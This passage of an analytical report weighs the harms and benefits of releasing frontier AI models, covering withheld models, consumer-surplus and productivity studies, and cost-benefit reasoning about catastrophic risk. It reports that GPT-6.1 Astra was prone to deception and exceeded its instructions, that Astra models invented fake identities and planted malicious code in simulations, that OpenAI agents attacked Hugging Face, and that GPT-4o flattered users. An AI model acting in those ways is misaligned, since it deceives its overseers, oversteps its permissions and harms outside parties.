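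Anthropic partly met this objection in June by adding organisations in power, water, healthcare and hardware, and in October it let open-source projects apply for free scans. Giving the model to every defender at once would also have given it to attackers, who don't have to wait for a patch. Schneier and Lie instead wanted independent audits, published performance data and funded access for researchers. Each additional user does add some risk of a leak like the one in 2016, when hackers published the US National Security Agency's tools, which others then used in the WannaCry attack.

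Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in April that Anthropic should instead release Mythos to everyone but make it refuse cyber requests, even if it refused too many at first. He thought that developers learn more about a model once people use it and that keeping models for internal use is risky. Anthropic did something very similar in June. In May it had said that no company yet had strong enough safeguards. By the June release, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on its new safeguards without finding a general way around them, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. The two months of restriction were therefore worthwhile only if the safeguards were not ready in April, and Anthropic has the best evidence on that.

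### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because of the model's own behaviour rather than the risk of criminal misuse. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. OpenAI said it would keep the underlying base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so the cancellation may turn out to be a delay.

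The benefit of holding back GPT-6.1 is hard to estimate, partly because the model already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, had similar faults. The AI Security Institute had just found that in simulations Astra invented fake identities and planted malicious code more often than earlier OpenAI models. Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore avoided only the extra harm it would have done. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but said that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. It is also not publicly known when a rival had an equivalent model.

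A model used inside the company can do harm even if its release is cancelled. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, which implies the agents were running without them. So a withheld model can have fewer safeguards than a released one, though it also has far fewer users.

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because competitors have strong financial reasons to decide differently. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, also welcomed the cancellation and called for independent oversight.

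### What four cases can support

| Case | What the developer feared | What it did | What followed | Time until a rival had an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Released larger versions over nine months | Little known misuse, even after full release | 6 months from the announcement |
| First Claude | Faster progress in AI capabilities | Kept it for research until March 2023 | ChatGPT alarmed Google anyway | 6–9 months from training |
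| Mythos Preview | Widespread hacking | Gave it to defenders, then released a version with hacking blocked | Many flaws found, few known open-source fixes, no clear jump in attacks | 6 months from the announcement, 8 from first having the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled the release but kept the base model | No observable effect yet | Unknown |

In the three cases with an estimate, holding a model back gained six to nine months before an equivalent appeared, similar to the usual gap between open-weight and closed models. Three cases with loosely defined equivalents can't establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that one developer can keep an ability out of circulation for years. They also count against the claim that a rival would have released the same thing within weeks.

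The cases are much weaker evidence of how much harm the developers prevented. No known disaster followed the decisions on GPT-2, Mythos or GPT-6.1, but three decisions are too few to rule out even a large risk. GPT-2's uneventful full release also doesn't show that a full release of Mythos would have been harmless, because writing plausible text and breaking into computers are different abilities.

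Secrecy also had a drawback. Anthropic kept quiet about the first Claude while withholding it, which gave rivals less to copy, but policymakers and the public didn't know during those months that such a chatbot existed. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and Anthropic announced Mythos while withholding them, which showed rivals what to aim for but also gave defenders a reason to prepare.

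## How large are the benefits, and did they depend on release?

According to the newest survey estimate, generative AI is worth about $183 billion a year to the Americans who use it. In randomised trials, people often work faster or better with AI, but researchers have so far found little or no effect on earnings, patients' health or the wider economy. Nearly all of this evidence compares having AI with not having it. A single release usually brings a much smaller benefit, because most users would otherwise have had an older model or a rival's.

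### The value of free products

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its price. A chatbot worth $30 a month to a user who pays $20 gives that user a surplus of $10. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the full $30, which gross domestic product (GDP) doesn't include because it measures what people spend. Most chatbot users pay nothing. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records covering 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9 percent paid for a major AI service in April 2026.

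To value a free product, economists can ask people how much money they would want to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis explored this method for digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018). In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson applied it to generative AI in *The Wall Street Journal* and estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). They multiplied an average value of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months, according to *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025).

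The full study is Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), *What is Generative AI Worth?*. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting $p = σ(α + β ln p)

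where σ is the same function that CAISI used to turn any number into a probability. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept, e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean value = ∫ [1 − σ(α + β ln p)] dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
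| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The $98 in the first estimate matches the July 2025 survey, so that estimate seems to combine a 2025 value with the number of users in 2024. The median in a smaller December 2024 survey was 52 cents, so the surplus that year may have been well below $97 billion. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

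The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12 percent refused to give it up even for $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they would have accepted $100, the mean would be about $48 lower and the annual surplus would be about $106 billion. If they would have demanded thousands of dollars, the published figure is too low.

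The offers in these surveys were hypothetical, so respondents gave up no real money by refusing them. In an earlier study of Facebook, participants risked actually losing access, according to slides by Brynjolfsson (2025). People who answer online surveys may also be unusually attached to digital tools. Some of what users value may be an advantage over other people, which is not a gain to users as a group. For example, a student might refuse $100 to give up a chatbot only because classmates would keep theirs.

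### Productivity

Two trials measured people's performance directly instead of relying on self-reports. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without AI. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained the most. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, tested 128 employees of an industrial company. Those with AI were faster at every task and did better work when they had to present existing knowledge or create something new, but they did worse work when they had to find things out.

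METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, developers from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI.

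Asking people directly avoids that problem, but people tend to overestimate their gains from AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR doubts that the gain was so large. Its own staff, who knew about the tendency to overestimate, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

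*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested whether such gains reach workers' pay by linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of earnings and hours. It compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024 it found no average effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent. However, 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, so employers may have gained output that does not appear in wage records. The data also end before the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

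More recently, economists at the Federal Reserve also judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but most of that rise began before generative AI spread.

### Learning

AI can help people learn, or it can do the work for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All then took a test without AI. Students who were allowed AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.19 across 14 other studies.

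A week later the gap was 3.9 points, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain about a fifth of the gain on the first test, because students in the AI group broke its rules more often. Nobody broke the rules on the second test. Students who had asked AI to explain things kept more of their advantage than those who had asked it to write the essay, but that comparison is less reliable because students chose how to use AI.

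Studies of whether using AI improves workers' own skills have had mixed results. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 573 consultants did data science tasks outside their expertise, some of them with ChatGPT and training. Those with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but afterwards, without it, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* found that AI improved the work of both junior and senior patent lawyers in a three-month trial. Senior lawyers who had used AI also showed better judgement than those who had not. Junior lawyers gained no skill on average, because more of them scored high but more also scored low.

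### Health

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes and warns of possible mistakes. It used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), so this evidence concerns one of the disputed releases. In an early study of 39,849 visits, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (Muriuki, 2025).

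Fewer errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Any short-term benefit was probably modest.

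The tool also gave some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8 percent), and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. In 118 visits (8.0 percent), risks recorded in the clinician's first notes were missing from the final version.

Other medical uses help staff more clearly than patients. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial of two systems that write up doctors' appointments. The systems did not save time consistently. They improved some measures of burnout but made clinically significant mistakes.

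### The value of having a model four months sooner

These studies mostly compare AI with no AI, but users who miss one release can usually turn to another model. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's paying customers stay for a year, and more customers switch around major releases. Older abilities also become cheap quickly. Demirer reports that the price of models matching the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold.

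The benefit of an earlier release is therefore

users × months gained × (monthly value with the release − monthly value of the best alternative)

Suppose a release makes a model available four months before a rival would have offered an equivalent. The table applies the March 2026 survey figures under three assumptions about what users would have had during those months.

| What users would have had instead | Value added per user per month | Benefit of the release |
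|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | $124.50 | $57.4 billion |
| AI worth what it was in July 2025 | $26.50 | $12.2 billion |
| AI with three-quarters of the improvement since July 2025 | $6.63 | $3.1 billion |

The last row is the most realistic for a typical new model, though the one-quarter share is only an assumption. Many releases contributed to the rise in value between the two surveys, and people also found new uses for models they already had. Even $3.1 billion may be too high, because it assumes every user gets the new model on the first day. Crediting the release with a full year of surplus would give $172.3 billion, more than 50 times as much.

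ChatGPT is a special case because most people had no similar product when it appeared. If its release moved the growth of AI use forward by four months and that shift has lasted, the total gain so far equals the surplus of the latest four months, or about $61 billion at the July 2026 rate. If AI use would have caught up within a year without the release, the gain is limited to that first year, when AI was less capable and had fewer users. A lasting shift would also have brought forward the harms of later models.

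### Which benefits needed a public release?

| Benefit | Access it required | Did it need a public release? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use of chatbots | Anyone can use the model | Yes, but a rival's release could also provide it |
| Decision support in clinics | An agreement with the clinics | No |
| Repairs to software flaws found with Mythos | Selected defenders | No |
| Mathematical proofs from internal models | The developer's own staff | No |
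| Better weather forecasts | A specialised weather model | No, and they are not a benefit of frontier models |

Several of the most important AI results in mathematics in 2026 came from internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic had not released. A developer can run such a model on a famous problem and publish the proof, and mathematicians can then use the result without the model, so these results should not count as benefits of release. Release does let outsiders work on problems the developer would not have chosen, and an evaluator can count what they achieve as a benefit of release.

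Lists of AI's benefits often include specialised systems too. Carollo and colleagues, for example, mention AlphaFold among the ways AI is speeding up research. AlphaFold and the models that forecast hurricanes are not general-purpose chatbots, and they would still have been available if GPT-4 or Claude had been kept private. They are therefore evidence about the value of AI as a whole rather than the value of releasing those chatbots.

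The Kenyan tool depended less clearly on public release, since OpenAI could have supplied GPT-4o to Penda Health without offering it to the public. However, small organisations often discover a use for a model only because they can try it without negotiating with the developer. A programme limited to chosen partners would probably miss many of these uses.

### Did ChatGPT make people take AI risk seriously?

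Some people who worry about AI think ChatGPT's greatest benefit was the alarm it caused. In online discussions in 2023, one defender of OpenAI argued that its products impressed people but also had flaws that worried them, which made public debate about AI more concrete. Another participant thought excitement and investment were bound to come eventually, and that it was better for them to come while there was still time to regulate.

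Critics replied that the benefits of a release might have happened anyway. Without ChatGPT, they argued, some later product would have alarmed the public. If AI had also progressed more slowly until then, people might have had just as long to prepare between the alarm and the arrival of AGI. The release would then have increased investment without giving people more time to prepare.

Both sides are arguing about the difference between two dates:

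change in warning time = how much sooner the public noticed − how much sooner AGI arrives

Suppose that without ChatGPT, the public would not have noticed AI progress until GPT-4 came out about fifteen weeks later. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, as Paul Christiano guessed, its release added a net 11 to 14 weeks of warning. If it brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as his critic guessed, the net effect ranges from 7 weeks gained to 1 week lost. Researchers already working on the problem did not need the warning, so any acceleration only reduced the time they had.

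The disagreement also depends on what limits progress in AI. If AGI has to wait for computing power to become cheap enough, early products give people warning without bringing AGI much closer. If AGI depends mainly on new ideas, early products encourage rivals to look for the next idea sooner. One critic who favoured the second view guessed that, without OpenAI, a system like ChatGPT would have taken another three to seven years. But that guess is about OpenAI's research over several years, not the decision to release ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic already had their own chatbots when ChatGPT came out.

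A later launch might also have caused less alarm by spreading the same progress over a longer period. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 appeared within four months of one another. But the best-known public warnings came after GPT-4. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. This fits Christiano's view that GPT-4 would have alerted people anyway, though ChatGPT may have made them more receptive.

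To partly test whether ChatGPT gave governments a real head start, an evaluator could count parliamentary debates, government consultations and news reports about AI risk in each week. A large rise before GPT-4's release would suggest a real head start. If nearly all of the rise came later, the head start was probably small.

### Outside safety research

Outside researchers can test a released model without working for its developer, and they often find faults the developer missed. But the gain from a release is only the research they could not have done without it, or could have done only later with a rival's model.

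ChatGPT probably benefited researchers less than the public. Safety researchers could already use closely related models through OpenAI's paid interface, and one participant in the 2023 discussions thought ChatGPT had not changed their work much. Another replied that language models had overturned earlier assumptions about how advanced AI would behave, so much of the research done before them would have produced nothing useful. If so, getting such models sooner may have given researchers more useful time before AGI, even if it also brought AGI closer. This is a stronger argument for building the models than for releasing them to everyone, since a developer can give researchers access privately.

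When access is private, the developer chooses who gets it and can restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of the company's pace of development. A public release makes it harder for the developer to hide bad results.

Some research also needs many ordinary users. Researchers could measure the abuse of Grok because it happened in public, and complaints about GPT-4o's flattery came from people using it in daily life. Such findings can make later models safer. But when researchers study harm that the release itself caused, the lesson should count as a benefit only if it prevents further harm and a smaller trial would not have taught it.

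## Can the harms and benefits be added up into one verdict?

An evaluator can add up the harms and benefits, but for a frontier model the total may depend mostly on how much each week of lost preparation raises the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Two people who agree on every measured effect can therefore reach opposite verdicts.

### A worked example

To estimate net harm or benefit, an evaluator lists the effects, estimates a range for each, and removes what would have happened anyway. The evaluator then converts the rest to a common unit where that is defensible, and checks which inputs could change the sign of the total.

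Suppose a developer releases a chatbot four months before a rival would have released an equivalent. It gives 60 million Americans $5 a month more value than older models did. Criminals use it to steal an extra $50 million a month, and it causes five extra deaths a month among its users. All of these numbers are invented. To put the deaths in dollars, the evaluator can use the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies apply to safety rules, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

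| Effect | First year | Four months before the rival | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | +$1.2 billion | +$0.6 to +$2.4 billion |
| Fraud | $600 million | $200 million | −$0.2 billion | −$0.1 to −$0.5 billion |
| Deaths | 60 | 20 | −$0.2 billion | $0 to −$0.6 billion |
| Total | | | +$0.8 billion | |

The total stays positive if any one input is set to its worst estimate. With the lowest estimate of the benefit, for example, it is +$0.2 billion. If all three inputs are at their worst, the total falls to −$0.5 billion. The measured effects therefore favour the release, though not decisively.

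Now suppose the release also brought AGI forward by three weeks, which is within Paul Christiano's guess of one to four weeks for ChatGPT. If those weeks would have gone into preparation, losing them has a cost:

cost = weeks lost × added risk of catastrophe per week × value of the lives at stake

The benefits went to Americans, so for consistency the evaluator counts only American lives. At $10 million each, 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion.

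| Added risk per week lost | Cost of three weeks | Net effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$0.8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | $0.1 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $1.0 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10.2 billion | −$9.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $102 billion | −$101 billion |

The release did net harm if each lost week added a risk of more than about 1 in 13 million. At 1 in a million per week, it did more than ten times as much harm as the measured effects did good. No experiment could distinguish that risk from zero. Better data on users would not settle the question either, because doubling the benefit only raises the threshold to about 1 in 5 million.

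### How much risk does a lost week add?

People who have thought hard about this disagree widely. In one online discussion, a participant put the chance of an AI takeover at 30 percent and guessed that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. The participant thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut the chance of a takeover by a third to a half, which is 10 to 15 percentage points, or at least 1 in 1,050 for each week of the pause. The other participant doubted that a one-year pause would reduce the risk meaningfully, because safety research depends on feedback from real use.

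The first estimate is for a pause at a time when AI can already do safety research, and a week in 2022 was probably worth much less. But even if it was worth only a thousandth as much, losing it would be as bad as a risk of about 1 in 2 million that everyone dies, which is enough to make the net result in the example negative.

Another approach is to put a price on delay directly. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, considers about $0.5 billion for postponing misaligned AI by a day. At that rate, three weeks would be worth $10.5 billion, close to the 1-in-a-million row. One participant pointed out that the price could not hold for many days, because donors would run out of money.

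Getting advanced AI sooner could also lower the risk of extinction. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, published a simple model based on a survey in which the median respondent saw a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 points from AI. If advanced AI ended the other risks, getting it a year sooner would reduce them by 0.16 points. Getting it three weeks sooner would reduce them by about 0.0095 points, worth $323 billion at the values used above. But a rise in AI risk from 5 percent to 5.01 percent would cancel that gain.

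Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster progress might be safer. A civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets richer sooner, so it is willing to give up more for safety. Their result applies to progress that speeds up every sector equally, so it doesn't cover a release that speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research.

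### Does an early release use up time or help people adjust?

OpenAI argued in February 2023 that releasing successive models lets people, governments and institutions adjust gradually. Sam Altman suggested that the safest path was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, because a later start would leave more computing power available for a sudden jump. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* replied that ChatGPT had shortened the time available and made coordination between developers harder.

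Scott Alexander made a different objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argued that a developer aiming for gradual adjustment would release one model, wait for society to adapt, and then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out within months of each other.

Alexander thought the better argument for speed was that a developer could build a lead now and use it to slow down later, when safety researchers would have more dangerous models to study. This works only if the developer keeps its lead, if time is worth much more later than now, and if companies and governments then act responsibly. He doubted all three, noting that rivals had matched OpenAI's earlier advances within months.

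There is a good case for the second condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after an AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can then test the real system. If a release takes away three weeks now and adds one week later, it breaks even when the later week is worth three present ones. But someone has to use the later week for a pause, which an early release doesn't guarantee and may make harder by strengthening rivals.

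An evaluator can at least check whether society adjusted between releases. New laws, detection tools and school policies count in a release's favour if, without it, they would have come later relative to AGI.

### Lives, dignity and who bears the harm

At $10 million per life, one death in the example offsets $5 of extra value for each of 2 million people. Deciding whether to release a useful medical tool also means trading small benefits against rare deaths, so people who reject that exchange outright can't avoid the problem by refusing to put a value on a life. The exchange is easiest to defend when the people who benefit also bear the risk, and much harder when the victims never used the model, as is the case for most fraud victims.

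Cost-benefit analysis usually counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. An evaluator who cares about who bears the harm can give it extra weight. In the example, the measured harms total $0.4 billion and the benefit $1.2 billion, so the benefit no longer exceeds the harms if each dollar of harm counts at least three times as much as a dollar of benefit.

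Giving extra weight to the worst off can favour speed over caution. Bostrom argues that prioritising people who are old, sick or poor favours launching superintelligence earlier, because they have the most to gain from it and the least to lose.

Loss of dignity has no obvious dollar value, but an evaluator can calculate what value would change the verdict. Suppose 20 million people each got $1 of enjoyment from Grok's image editing, and the feature led to 1.5 million extra sexualised images. The benefit would outweigh the harm only if the images did less than about $13 of harm each, on average. Most people can judge whether the harm is below $13 without naming an exact figure. But someone who thinks it is always wrong to publish such images for other people's amusement will reject the calculation whatever dollar value it uses.

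### Existing people and future people

Counting future people makes a catastrophe worse, though the risk threshold in the example is already very low without them. Jones considers adding one future generation, as large as the present population, whose members have twice as much to lose. That triples the value at stake and would lower the threshold from 1 in 13 million per week to 1 in 38 million. Jones's own model estimates how much to spend on reducing AI risk over a decade. Counting that generation raises the best annual amount from 15.8 percent of GDP to 29.5 percent. The best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, so the size of the risk matters more than counting one future generation.

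If trillions of possible future people count as much as people alive today, even a tiny risk outweighs every measured benefit. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* responds that only short-term effects are predictable enough to use, since experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out the distant future, but it doesn't justify ignoring a catastrophe that could kill people alive today.

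Counting only existing people can also favour speed. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. If a successful AGI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, bringing it forward by a week would save about 1.2 million people, or 1 in 7,000 of the world's population. The acceleration would then do net harm only if losing a week of preparation raised the risk of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 7,000. This threshold is nearly 2,000 times as high as the one in the example, mostly because the example left out this benefit of AGI.

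Estimates of how much risk is worth taking to build superintelligence differ just as widely. In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence raises life expectancy from 40 more years to 1,400, so launching it increases expected lifespan if the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead counts the benefit as faster consumption growth, of up to 30 percent a year, and finds that the risk should be below 0.28 percent. These limits concern the decision to build superintelligence, so an evaluator can't apply them directly to the release of a chatbot. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the kind of accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

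### One verdict or several?

An evaluator can also judge each effect separately. In the example, the release was good for users, bad for fraud victims and fatal for about 20 people, and its effect on catastrophic risk is unknown. Separate judgments give readers more information than a single total and let them apply their own values. But this approach does not settle whether the developer should have released the model.

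*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares several ways of making such decisions. It describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to highly uncertain, safety-critical decisions and to harms that nobody can quantify. Multi-criteria analysis scores and weights each effect instead of pricing it. The table applies two sets of weights to invented scores on a scale from −10 to +10.

| Effect | Score | Weight for evaluator A | Weight for evaluator B |
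|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | +5 | 60% | 25% |
| Fraud | −1 | 20% | 10% |
| Deaths | −3 | 10% | 25% |
| Lost preparation | −4 | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted total | | +2.1 | −1.2 |

The method can include benefits that are hard to price, such as the outside scrutiny and diffusion of power that Tse and colleagues credit to open-weight models. The two evaluators still disagree, but readers can see that this is because they weight the harms and benefits differently. The main weakness is that a score of −4 for lost preparation has no clear meaning, and such a small number can make an enormous possible loss easy to overlook.

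Threshold rules set a limit on harm that benefits cannot override. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a legal benchmark of $1 billion in harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible by their success rate and the harm each success does. It estimates about $55.9 billion in harm for a model as capable as GPT-5.5, and $49.9 billion for models from before the latest cyber advances. On those figures, the limit would also rule out unrestricted release of much weaker models.

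Other thresholds exclude most ordinary harm. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud and the Grok images would not meet these criteria.

Separate verdicts can also mislead when effects offset each other. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both get the newest AI model. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defenders' welfare score hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. An evaluator who reported only the attacks would miss the help that defenders received.

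The most useful verdict is therefore usually a set of separate results with a conditional total. In the example, the total would be "net good if each lost week adds less than about 1 in 13 million to the risk of catastrophe". Readers who disagree about the risk can then use the same evaluation.

### Overall judgements without estimates

Most published verdicts on releases don't add up the harms and benefits. For example, *The Great AI Release*, an essay from the United Nations University, concludes that releasing generative AI to the public more slowly and prioritizing science "could have captured most of AI's benefits" while avoiding many of the risks.

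Whether that is true depends on what "most" and "many" mean. In the example, with $1.2 billion of benefit and $0.4 billion of measured harm, a slower release that kept 80 percent of the benefit and avoided 40 percent of the harm would lose $240 million of benefit to avoid $160 million of harm. If it kept 90 percent and avoided 60 percent, it would lose $120 million of benefit to avoid $240 million of harm. Both cases fit the essay's wording, but only the second supports its conclusion.

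The essay's main example of a scientific benefit is AlphaFold, which did not depend on releasing chatbots. It lists harms such as deepfakes, job losses and weaker critical thinking without estimating how much of each came from early release. It also concedes that restricting AI to institutions was impractical, partly because open models such as LLaMA would have reached the public anyway. LLaMA came out after ChatGPT, so an evaluator would first have to ask whether Meta would have released it when it did without ChatGPT.

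Judging effects one by one still requires assigning them weights. *Was releasing Claude-3 net negative?* defends that release and calls even its worst case, a three-month acceleration of AGI, marginal. But at a risk of 1 in a million per week, the example's method would put the cost of those three months at about $44 billion.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

An evaluator who already knows what happened may misjudge what people could have expected, an error called hindsight bias. In the experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it more likely, even when it was false. They were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

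Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a successful replication, with 608 participants, of a related finding that results seem less surprising once people know them. The average effect was moderate, at 0.40 standard deviations.

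People rate the same decision as better when it happens to turn out well, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey showed this in 1988 with only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They fixed their analysis in advance, showed each person only one version of the outcome, and found the same bias.

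Both biases could affect judgements of AI releases. Little misuse is known to have followed the full release of GPT-2, so OpenAI's caution can look foolish even if it was reasonable at the time. The abuse of Grok can look more predictable now than it was beforehand, so an evaluator should check which warnings xAI had at the time.

Forecasts recorded before release help with both problems. They show what people expected, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory. A reviewer who doesn't yet know the outcome can also judge the decision from the forecasts and the available options. In one long-running argument about the pace of AI, a participant pressed an opponent to record predictions so that five years later they would not both claim that events had proved them right.

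A single forecast is hard to score, because an event with a 10 percent chance sometimes happens. But suppose a developer gives each of 20 independent harms a 10 percent chance, and eight occur. If the forecasts had been accurate, the chance of eight or more would have been less than 1 in 1,000, so the developer was almost certainly too optimistic. This test is rarely possible for catastrophic risks, so a recorded forecast of one mainly shows how much risk the developer thought it was taking and whether the expected benefits could have justified it.

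## What do developers publish after release, and what must they publish?

After a release, developers publish a good deal about narrow questions, such as who misused a model or why an update went wrong. None of the main documents they publish estimates the release's net effect, and the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't require such an estimate.

| Document | Question it answers | Estimate of a counterfactual | Estimate of net effect |
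|---|---|---|---|
| Threat report | Who misused the model, and how? | Partial, when the developer judges how much AI added | No |
| Failure analysis | What went wrong, and why did the developer miss it? | Rarely | No |
| Usage study | What do people use the model for? | No | No |
| Incident report | What did a model do that it should not have done? | No | No |
| Periodic risk report | How likely are the developer's models to contribute to a catastrophe? | Not for a particular release | No |

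Threat reports come closest to showing what would have happened without a given model, but the estimates in Anthropic's reports compare using Claude with using no AI, not with using a rival's model.

### Failure analyses

In March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which looked back on almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, its best language model at the time. OpenAI had expected influence operations to be one of the main dangers. It reported stopping hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not foreseen some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. Its examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

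This is a rare case of a developer comparing its predictions with what happened. But OpenAI did not publish how often each kind of misuse occurred or how much harm it caused. The comparison also covers only the misuse that OpenAI noticed. People running influence operations try harder to hide than people selling fake cures, so finding few such operations is weak evidence that the original fear was mistaken.

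OpenAI gave a more specific account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

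Before launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

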